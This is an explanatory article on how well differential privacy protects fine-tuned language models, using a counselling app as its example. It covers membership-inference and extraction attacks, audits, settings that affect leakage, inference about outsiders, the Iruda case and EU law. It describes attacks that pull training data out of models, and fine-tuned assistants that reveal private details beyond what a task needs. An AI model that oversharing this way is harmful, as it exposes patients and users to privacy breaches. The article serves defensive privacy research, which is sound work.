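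To test membership inference, they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 news items and used 1,000 others as non-members. Their attacker has the model generate text, trains a reference model on that text, and compares how the two models' probabilities change when an item is slightly reworded. Without differential privacy, the attack on GPT-2 XL had an AUC of 0.978 after full fine-tuning and above 0.80 after LoRA. With differential privacy, the AUC fell to about 0.58 for all four methods.

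Reducing ε further hardly changed the AUC. Du and colleagues suggest that even a little noise is enough to disrupt what the attack relies on. Part of the remaining 0.58 may not come from memorisation, because the members came from the collection's training set and the non-members from its test set, and the two sets could differ slightly. Prefix-tuning and P-tuning had AUCs of only about 0.60 without differential privacy, so noise could not lower them much.

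These are averages, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites work by Maricato in which overall membership scores hid leakage concentrated in individual records.

Du and colleagues planted the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in a collection of Wikipedia text to test extraction. They had the model generate 1,000 different completions and ranked them by how closely they matched the true code. They then calculated exposure, which is log₂(1,000) minus log₂ of the rank of the best match. Exposure is about 10 if the best match comes first and 1 if it comes 500th. Without differential privacy, full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the maximum, so the models could print the code. With differential privacy, exposure fell sharply even at ε = 50.

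The privacy guarantee is too weak to explain that drop. It covered single records, but the planted sentence made up 0.25% of the 36,718 training samples, or about 92 copies. By the group rule, the ε for the code was about 92 × 50 = 4,600. Private training still stopped the attack, presumably because clipping and noise kept the model from fitting any one sentence closely.

The same repetition may explain why LoRA leaked so much without differential privacy. Bossy and colleagues found very little exact copying at low ranks, but they repeated their records only ten times.

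*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters. After private fine-tuning at privacy budgets from ε = 0.05 to ε = 16, with secrets repeated up to eight times, the model showed no measurable memorisation in any of 28 settings, and no extraction succeeded. Two larger models leaked secrets of every tested length after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also warns that extracting a planted secret is not evidence of a leak if the attacker could have guessed it without the model. A random safe code would therefore make a good test secret, unlike a single diagnosis.

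### The evidence on dialogue

Most of these tests used news, encyclopaedia text or emails. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) included SAMSum, a collection of English dialogues with summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters, and counted each chunk of 256 tokens as one unit.

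The weaker of their two main attacks compares the fine-tuned model with the public base model. The stronger one compares it with a "shadow" model, which the attacker trains in the same way on a different part of the same collection. The table gives the AUC for the dialogues.

| Fine-tuning | Attack | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Base model | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Full | Shadow model | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
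| LoRA, rank 8 | Base model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Shadow model | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

An attacker who had only the base model could do no better than guess once training was private, but an attacker with a shadow model still did well at ε = 8. Training a shadow model requires similar conversations, which another clinic in the federation would have.

However, some of the shadow-model results can't be right as measures of leakage. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee limits the AUC to at most about 0.525, but the table shows 0.62 for full fine-tuning, and the same attack reached 0.80 on computer code. Either the software did not meet its stated privacy budget, or the attack detected something other than what the model had memorised. The second could have happened if the shadow model's training data included the texts used as non-members. The attack could then separate the two groups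 partly by which texts the shadow model had been trained on.

Marek and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs an ε of about 0.1 or less. This limit may be stricter than necessary because it rests largely on the shadow-model results. Their results suggest that text resembling the base model's original training data leaks more at the same ε. At ε = 8, the shadow-model attack had an average AUC of 0.78 on such text, compared with 0.73 on the dialogues and a set of German encyclopaedia articles.

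The test of MindChat used counselling dialogues, but they were synthetic, and the noise was probably much smaller than stated. None of these experiments applied client-level privacy to real counselling sessions. A correctly trained model for Denise's app would probably resist the simpler attacks too, but this is extrapolated from experiments that protected smaller units and used other kinds of text.

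### Models with the same ε can leak different amounts

After choosing ε, a developer still has to choose the batch size (the number of examples used per step), the number of steps and the learning rate. The privacy accountant then calculates how much noise the batch size and number of steps require. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Empirical Privacy Variance* whether these choices affect what a model reveals.

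The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,000 Enron emails, and two sizes of Llama 2 on TOFU, a set of profiles of invented authors. For Llama 2, they tried 60 combinations of settings in each experiment. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement, because a model that learns nothing from the data can't leak it. Then they tried to extract secrets, for example by asking which genre an invented author writes in and checking whether the correct answer appeared.

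In one experiment, Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters all had the same privacy guarantee of ε = 8, but the share of authors' genres they revealed ranged from almost none to more than 80%. Changing the settings affected the results much more than repeating a run with different random numbers. The spread grew with model size, the amount of data and ε.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a maximum, so two models can both stay within it while one leaks much more than the other. Hu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the standard proof covers an attacker who sees every noisy step of training, but their attacker saw only the final model, and some settings may hide more of the earlier steps than others. Second, training runs with the same guarantee at one value of δ may have different guarantees at others. In their calculations, three runs all satisfied ε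 = 4 at a δ of 1 in a million but had different guarantees at every other δ.

The privacy guarantee covered single training samples, but in the experiment with the widest spread, the researchers had expanded the data fourfold by paraphrasing. An author's genre therefore appeared in at least four samples, so its combined ε was at least 32. At that level, the theorem sets no useful limit on how much the secret can leak.

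A successful test of one model therefore doesn't carry over to another, and each version needs its own test. Suppose the app's developer tests a model trained with ε = 4 and finds little leakage. If the developer later trains a new version with ε = 2 but a higher learning rate, it could leak more than the first, despite its stricter guarantee.

An audit with planted records may not be a good substitute for testing extraction directly. In audits by Hu and colleagues, the minimum ε had almost no correlation (−0.13) with how much the models revealed. They could not tell whether the audits were too weak or the two are really unrelated.

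### Choosing settings that leak less

The learning rate, number of training steps and batch size all affected memorisation. In the experiments on emails, the learning rate had the largest effect and batch size the smallest. The usual advice for private training is to increase all three, because that gives a more useful model at the same ε, but Hu and colleagues found that it also increases memorisation.

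They propose rules for comparing two sets of settings with the same ε:

- If the product of batch size and steps is the same, and so is the learning rate, choose the larger batch and fewer steps. For example, 100 steps with batches of 2,000 should leak less than 400 steps with batches of 500.
- If the product of all three settings is the same, choose the lower learning rate.
- If one set is lower in at least one setting and no higher in the others, choose that one.

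When several sets remain, they choose the one that produces the least useful model above the "good enough" threshold. Models chosen this way consistently leaked less than the most useful model did.

Hu and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from trying many settings. A developer working with patients' conversations can avoid that loss by applying the rules before training starts. In federated training, the number of clients per round would replace the batch size, but Hu and colleagues did not test the rules there.

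### The cost in usefulness and computation

Noise makes it harder for a model to learn. Du and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. Differential privacy raised perplexity for every fine-tuning method, and raised it further as ε fell. The increase was fairly small for full fine-tuning and LoRA, but so large for prefix-tuning that Du and colleagues advise against using that method with differential privacy. Prefix-tuning may have done worse because all of the noise falls on a small set of numbers that control the whole output.

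A developer can make up for some of the loss with more computation. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, the model with clipped gradients and no noise took about 1,200 steps to predict new emails as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model. With a noise multiplier of 1/256, it took about 2,700 steps, which used each email about five times on average. The noise multiplier of 5 in the earlier examples is 1,280 times as large, so the developer would need many more people in each round as well as extra steps.

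Protecting whole users reduces model quality more than protecting single examples. Google researchers compared picking users at random with picking examples at random. Both methods first capped how many examples each user could contribute.

Earlier calculations implied that ε grows exponentially with the cap when the developer picks examples. Ganesh and Charles report a new proof that it grows almost linearly, so the same guarantee requires much less noise. But picking examples worked better only on the news articles, and only when the privacy requirement was strict or computing power was limited. Picking users is therefore normally the better choice for a developer with plenty of computing power and a moderate ε.

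The cap also discards training data. For the method that picks examples, the researchers found that the median number of examples per user worked well as the cap. Suppose five people have had 2, 4, 6, 20 and 50 conversations with a counselling app. The median is 6, so the developer would keep 24 of the 82 conversations. Denise, who has had 50, would lose 44 of them. A higher cap would keep more of her history but require more noise for everyone.

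### How many clients a useful model needs

The keyboard experiment by McMahan and colleagues is the best public guide among the studies discussed so far. In that experiment, the model's accuracy depended on the total length of the noise relative to the clipping limit. The table uses the experiment's results to estimate how many phones the counselling app would need in each round with a noise multiplier of 5. The first adapter is the small one from the earlier examples. The second has 17 million numbers, about as many as the rank-16 adapter that Sarwar and Dipta used.

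| Length of noise ÷ clipping limit | Next-word accuracy in the keyboard experiment | Phones needed, small adapter | Phones needed, realistic adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Too low to be useful | 110 | 1,800 |
| 0.93 | 16.3% | 1,400 | 22,000 |
| 0.23 | 17.5% | 5,500 | 89,000 |
| No noise or clipping | 17.6% | – | – |

These are rough extrapolations. The app might need more phones than the table suggests, because the keyboard model trained for thousands of rounds, which gave the noise more time to cancel out than 25 rounds would. It might also need fewer, because fine-tuning starts with a model that already writes well and has less to learn. Neither correction would make private training workable for the twenty clinics, since their noise with the realistic adapter would be about 1,000 times as long as the clipping limit.

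### Who bears the cost

The studies above report average usefulness over whole collections, which can hide large losses for small groups. There is strong reason to expect private training to serve some people worse than others, because clipping and noise suppress patterns that only a few clients share.

Suppose some of the app's users write in a dialect that the base model handles badly, and learning the dialect takes up 5% of each of their updates. If k phones push the model in this direction in every round, their combined push, relative to the accumulated noise in that direction, is

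k × 0.05 × √T/z.

With 25 rounds and z = 5, √T/z is 1, so twenty speakers would produce a push only as large as the noise, and the model would probably learn little of their dialect. Two hundred speakers would produce a push ten times as large, and the model could learn their dialect.

The total number of phones doesn't appear in the formula. Adding 10,000 users who write standard English would reduce the noise in the average, but it would also shrink the dialect speakers' contribution to it by the same factor. The model improves for dialect speakers only if more people who write like them join.

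The noise hides a mention of Colm's drinking on five phones just as it hides a dialect shared by the owners of five phones, because the guarantee depends on how many clients share something, not on whether it is secret. A developer who increases the noise to protect groups of five will also make the model worse at learning from such groups.

Clipping could add to the problem. If the model predicts someone's messages badly, that person's update may be unusually long, and clipping shortens the longest updates the most. That person then has no more influence than anyone else, even though the model has the most to learn from their messages. This may not happen often, since Kandpal and colleagues found that users with an unusual repeated phrase did not have larger gradients than other users.

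In counselling, some of the most important patterns are rare. A few patients might describe an overdose indirectly, in words that no other patient uses. A model that has not learned from these messages could draft a reply suited to ordinary sadness, and its average score would hardly change, because such messages are a tiny share of the total.

The developer can reduce this risk without weakening anyone's privacy. Counsellors can write examples of rare crises, and the developer can pay speakers of a dialect to write conversations. The developer can train the model on this text without adding noise, because the text contains no private conversations. Other examples of the same kind can be used to test the model separately for each group. If the model handles crisis messages badly, the developer can leave them entirely to human counsellors.

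## What noise in training leaves exposed when the model is in use

If the app's developer trains the counselling model on 10,000 phones, clips every update, adds enough noise and states the privacy budget correctly, the finished model depends very little on the data from Denise's phone. But the training noise does little to stop people from using the model's general knowledge to judge someone who never took part, or to protect the new private text that the surrounding software handles every day.

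### Judging a stranger from general patterns

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explained what the definition leaves out with the example of a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study links smoking to disease. On this view, the study does not leak the smoker's information, because his premiums would rise even if he had not taken part. Rinberg and Pawelczyk quote the passage in *When is Differentially Private Finetuning Private?*

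A counselling model can support the same kind of inference. Suppose 1,000 of the app's 10,000 users have depression, and 80 of them write that they "can't see the point of getting up". Of the other 9,000 users, 45 write the same thing. The phrase is 16 times as common among users with depression (8% against 0.5%). Owen, who has never used the app, writes it in a message to a company where he has applied for a job. If the company initially thought there was a 10% chance that he had depression (odds of 1 to 9), the phrase raises that to 64% (odds of 16 to 9).

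Removing any one of the 80 users from the training data would lower the ratio from 16 to 15.8, and the company's estimate would still be 64%. The earlier limit of 23% at ε = 1 doesn't apply here, because it concerns whether one particular phone took part. Noise probably wouldn't stop the model from learning the phrase either. The earlier calculation for dialect speakers showed that when a pattern makes up 5% of the update from each of 80 phones, its combined effect on the model is four times as large as the noise's.

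People disagree about whether this breaches Owen's privacy. Frank McSherry, another of the definition's inventors, distinguishes "your secrets" from "secrets about you". Owen's depression would be a secret about him, which the company worked out from a message he chose to send and from general knowledge about depression. Using that knowledge doesn't betray the people it was learned from, just as a doctor who recognises an illness in a stranger doesn't betray former patients.

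The opposing view starts from contextual privacy, the idea that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. Owen wrote to a recruiter about a job, and the recruiter turned his message into a medical opinion. Rinberg and Pawelczyk describe a privacy attack as learning something about a person that they did not expect the attacker to learn. People decide what to say partly by guessing what their listeners know. Pregnancy can change a woman's sense of taste, so a very astute colleague could detect it from her snacks, but few women would think to hide them. A model trained on much of the internet makes people's guesses about what others know far less reliable.

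Both views seem right, but about different acts. The developer held none of Owen's data and did not wrong him by training the model, but the company wronged him when it used the model to assess his health.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, makes a similar distinction in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In its example, "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous information. If someone infers from it that Connor likes green, that conclusion is personal data about Connor, but the original statement remains anonymous. By the same reasoning, a company that records Owen as probably depressed holds personal data about him even if the model contains none.

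Rinberg and Pawelczyk go further and doubt that differential privacy is the right notion of privacy for fine-tuning. They expect the guarantee to mean less when the private text resembles what the base model already knows, and they want developers to report that similarity and the model's size along with ε. Their position paper has no experiments on private fine-tuning, but Marek and colleagues found somewhat more leakage at the same ε from text that resembled the base model's training data. The theorem still limits what Denise's phone adds to an attacker's knowledge in such cases, but the attacker may already be able to infer most of the private information from a capable base model.

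### How fine-tuning can make a model share too much

A fine-tuned model can also misuse information it has a legitimate reason to see. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text can make a model worse at judging what information to share with whom. The study tested six models, five from OpenAI and the open model Llama 3 8B, on two benchmarks.

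PrivacyLens contains 493 scenarios in which the model works as an assistant with access to emails, notes or a calendar. In one, a bank manager asks it to send his son some thoughts on savings for a school project, and the manager's notes mention a customer's surprisingly large balance. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model does not reveal such details. In CIMemories, which tests stored memory, the model receives a profile of an invented user with about 100 facts and has to write, for example, a loan application, which needs the user's income but not their medical history. The researchers used 100 scenarios from CIMemories and had another language model judge the answers.

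They report relative drops,

(score before − score after) / score before,

so a model that fell from 90% to 68% would have a drop of about 24%.

To isolate a cause, they wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. The assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant in one set of answers, and asked the user's permission before looking in the other. After training on the first set, models' scores fell by an average of 70.2% on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories, while training on the second set lowered scores by less than 1.5%. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop on PrivacyLens, at 98.1%. The exact size of these drops is uncertain, because the paper also describes a fall from about 90% to between 6% and 12%, and a 98.1% drop from 90% would leave less than 2%.

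The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on existing datasets, using 3,000 examples from each main one. EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, is the closest to counselling. The table gives the relative drop on PrivacyLens.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic dialogues | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with each user's age, job and similar details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
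| The same, with financial details added as well | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Program code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems produced a drop of only 1.7%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. None of the dialogues showed an assistant revealing something told in confidence. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general habit of treating any available information as fair to use. This would also explain the surprising result for program code, which involves no social interaction.

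In a published example, a user wants to ask a team leader for a different project, and the stored memory includes the suspension of the user's professional licence. The original GPT-4.1 wrote about a changed schedule, but the version trained on the proactive office assistant mentioned "the licensing situation". A clinic's model might similarly reveal private details about Denise if a counsellor asked it for a short letter to her pharmacy's landlord while it had her file open.

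The usual tests would not have caught the problem. After training on the empathetic or customer support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and their scores on common-sense questions stayed the same or improved.

Goel and colleagues also looked for the most damaging training examples by measuring how each one moved Llama's internal activity relative to the direction that separates discreet answers from leaky ones. The worst tended to be those in which someone described their feelings at length and the assistant responded with empathy, which describes most of a counselling transcript. Removing the worst 10% of the empathetic dialogues reduced the drop from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

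### Why client-level noise need not prevent this

Client-level noise hides any one client's contribution but preserves patterns that many clients share. It would therefore preserve a warm, attentive style that draws on everything the patient has said, because that style would appear in nearly every counselling conversation.

If 1% of the update from each of 10,000 phones reflects the same conversational style, their combined contribution is 100 times as large as the noise, by the same calculation as for the dialect speakers. The noise could hide everything particular to Denise while the model learned the style almost perfectly, including any bad habits that come with it.

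This is an inference from how the noise works. Goel and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, without differential privacy, and their data did not include real counselling sessions. Private training might reduce the effect, because it often makes models learn less from the data. Clipping could also help if most of the damaging examples came from a few clients. A developer could test this by training two models on the same synthetic conversations, one with noise and one without, and running both on PrivacyLens.

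The researchers also put up to 256 examples of overly proactive help in the prompt instead of the training data, and found no significant loss of privacy. A clinic could therefore avoid both this risk and memorisation if a model that hasn't been fine-tuned writes good enough drafts when given invented sessions in the prompt.

### Text that the training guarantee never covered

When a counsellor asks for a draft reply to Denise, the clinic's software builds a prompt from her new message, a stored summary of earlier sessions and perhaps a letter from her psychiatrist, retrieved from her file. The software sends the prompt to the model, which may run on another company's server. That company may keep logs, and its staff may read some of them to check quality. The original transcripts also remain at the clinic.

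Developers add the training noise before any of this happens. Even a model trained on no counselling sessions, for which ε would be zero, would expose the same prompts, summaries, letters and logs.

Noise can be added to the prompt itself, but a strong guarantee would make the reply useless. If the guarantee covers a whole prompt and ε is 1, any reply can be at most about 2.7 times as likely after one message as after another, apart from the small allowance δ, so the model would have to answer "I slept badly" and "I've taken all the tablets" in much the same way.

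In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with three others: removing sensitive words, processing the prompt with cryptography, and using software to judge which details suit the context. They argue that no single tool can offer strong protection, good answers, speed, flexibility and ease of use at once. Of the 31 research papers they reviewed, more than three quarters proposed a method meant for all uses of a language model, and more than half did not discuss its limitations. The 11 publicly available tools they examined were all for general chatbot use, and none used differential privacy. Nearly half simply ran the model on the user's own equipment.

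Word removal is popular because users can see what it does. But readers can often work out the missing words, as they can with redacted transcripts. In a counselling prompt, the sensitive words are also often the ones a good reply depends on. Without "bipolar", the model might draft a reply suited to ordinary low mood. The clinic can safely remove Denise's surname and the name of her village, but it needs other ways to protect the rest.

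Stored memory and retrieval add the risk of mixing up patients. If the software searches every file for passages similar to the current message, a session with Colm's sister might bring up Denise's notes about his drinking. The model could then repeat Denise's words from its prompt without having memorised anything.

The base model can also reveal data from its earlier training. Rinberg and Pawelczyk cite tests in which researchers asked GPT-4 for the email addresses of people in the Enron emails. When the email domain was known, it gave the right address for 6% to 21% of people with no examples in the prompt, and for 42% to 48% with five. Addresses at one company tend to follow a pattern, so some correct answers were probably guesses. Still, noise added during fine-tuning can't remove what the base model learned earlier. If Denise once described her diagnosis on a public forum, the base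 model may have learned it there, and the clinics' privacy budget would not include that risk.

### Iruda: private messages as ready-made replies

The South Korean chatbot Iruda shows how much can leak without any memorisation. Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in the role of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. The company had built it from private conversations on the messaging app KakaoTalk, which it had collected through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the country's privacy law.

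*Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) and the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *South Korea*, both report that the commission found two separate uses of the messages. Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a response database. When someone wrote to Iruda, the program replied with one of these sentences.

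The commission therefore established that private messages reached Iruda's replies directly through the database. Neither account reports a finding that the model had memorised sentences in its weights and reproduced them. Even if Scatter Lab had trained the part that selects replies with a very small ε, Iruda would still have sent strangers sentences that real women had written in private.

The design resembles the earlier example of a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record. If the program chose sentences at random, a single reply would have about a one in 100 million chance of exposing a particular sentence. But if 750,000 users each received 20 replies, the program would send 15 million sentences, and that particular sentence would have about a 14% chance of appearing at least once. The real program chose sentences to suit the conversation, so a sentence that fitted many conversations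 would have been much more likely to appear.

Scatter Lab also exposed stored text by publishing 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences together with AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sentences contained 22 first names, 34 place names and information about people's relationships. The commission ruled that publishing them broke the law on sharing pseudonymised data.

The company argued that users had agreed to all this because they accepted the two apps' terms by logging in, and those terms mentioned "new service development." But according to Park, the commission found that users could not have foreseen from those words that a new service might show their conversations to other people.

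In June 2025, a Seoul court reached a similar conclusion in a lawsuit by users. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that the company had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training counted as scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). It awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

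### When a model counts as anonymous in EU law

The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model itself, so developers have a strong reason to claim that differential privacy makes their models anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how authorities should assess such claims, and its starting point is that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

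For the model to qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model on a clinic's internal network may therefore need less testing than one anybody can download.

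The EDPB lists differential privacy among the training methods authorities should look for, but it does not specify a value of ε and treats no single measure as conclusive. Authorities should also examine the documentation and the results of attacks on the model. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test, which fits the earlier finding that testing with an older attack can greatly underestimate the risk.

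A small, correctly calculated ε would be valuable evidence, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An ε of 8 would be much weaker evidence unless the developer could show a tighter limit. The conditions must also hold for everyone whose data went into training, including Colm, whom a client-level guarantee doesn't count as a unit.

The draft guidelines of July 2026 update the 2014 advice that the Opinion relied on. They were open for consultation until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), so the final text may differ. They take account of a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, and under them the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. An assessment may need to consider what neighbours, partners, rogue employees and the police know. If the clinics publish their model, an assessment that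 considers only strangers would miss the people most likely to recognise Denise.

One of the tests in the draft closely resembles differential privacy. An assessor can check whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his own data by comparing results produced with and without his records. If the conclusion follows equally well from both, it comes from general knowledge about the population and does not count against anonymity. The company's guess about Owen would pass this test.

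The comparison leaves out all data relating to John Smith, whoever supplied them. For Colm, the assessor would have to leave out the data about him on all five phones, so a developer who relies on a client-level guarantee should also calculate the weaker guarantee for the group of five phones.

The law might also change. The European Commission has proposed a new definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this definition because it would significantly narrow the concept (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

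### Consent, purpose, deletion and courts

The clinics process personal data while they train the model, so they need a legal basis for the training even if the finished model is anonymous. For health data, they also need an exemption from a short list, such as explicit consent. The EDPB's Opinion does not analyse these exemptions, but it cites a court ruling on collections that mix sensitive and other data. Under that ruling, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole collection if it contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated out, unless an exemption applies. Almost any counselling transcript would be such a collection.

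Denise gave her clinic information so that it could treat her. Training a model to help other patients is a different purpose, even if the developer adds noise. The EDPB expects developers to explain in some detail what kind of model they are building and how they intend to use it. In the Iruda case, the phrase "new service development" was not enough to cover training, which suggests that a vague sentence in the terms would be risky in South Korea too. If the developer relies on its own legitimate interests instead of consent, people have a right to object.

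After training, the clinic can still delete Denise's transcripts, but the model has already learned from them. A strong guarantee means the model would probably be much the same without her, which is a good argument that little of her data remains in it. But the guarantee doesn't delete anything, and whether she can demand more would depend partly on whether the model counts as anonymous. Only retraining without her data, or discarding the model, would fully remove her influence. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had decided to destroy both its database and its trained model once the investigations ended.

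The EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, so that use should not be unlawful just because the clinics trained the model unlawfully. Authorities could still punish the original violation. If the model retains personal data, authorities have to decide case by case whether its continued use is lawful, and another company that adopts the model is expected to check how its developer obtained the data.

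Training noise also gives no protection against a court order for stored text. The nurse practitioner who sued her employer lost control of her therapy messages because Talkspace still had them. A court could also order a clinic to hand over Denise's transcripts, the prompts that quote them and any logs of the model's replies. The clinic can object that an order is too broad, but it is more dependable to have already deleted any text it no longer needs and has no duty to keep.

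### A control for each exposure

The table lists the most direct control for each exposure. Most of these controls are part of the software and organisation around the model, so a developer can adopt them whether or not it used differential privacy in training.

| What stays exposed | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inferences about strangers | Restrict access to the model, and ban its use for assessing job applicants, customers or staff | Someone else can train a similar model |
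| Oversharing after fine-tuning | Test on PrivacyLens before and after training, filter out the most damaging examples, and give the model only the parts of a file that the task requires | Benchmarks cover only some situations |
| New prompts | Run the model on the clinic's own computers or on attested hardware, and remove names it doesn't need | The clinic's staff can still read the prompts |
| Stored memory | Keep a separate memory for each patient, let the patient see and delete it, and set an expiry date | The model can still misuse facts about the right patient |
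| Retrieved documents | Check access rights before each search, and never use private messages as ready-made replies | An authorised user can still copy the text elsewhere |
| Logs and human review | Turn off logging of message text where possible, delete the rest quickly, and ask permission before anyone reads it | Safety checks and legal duties may require some records |
| Original transcripts | Encrypt them, record who opens them, and delete training copies when training ends | The clinic may have to keep the medical record itself |
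| Data in the base model | Choose a model with documented training data, and test it for personal details before fine-tuning | No test can find everything |
| Missing consent or a changed purpose | Ask patients specifically about training, and leave out those who decline | Colm is not a patient, so nobody asks him |

Running the model on the clinic's own computers gives more protection than any other single decision, because it keeps prompts, memory, retrieved documents and logs away from an outside company. But the clinic must then secure all of them itself, and a small clinic may do that less well than a specialist provider. Attested hardware with no stored logs might be safer for such a clinic.
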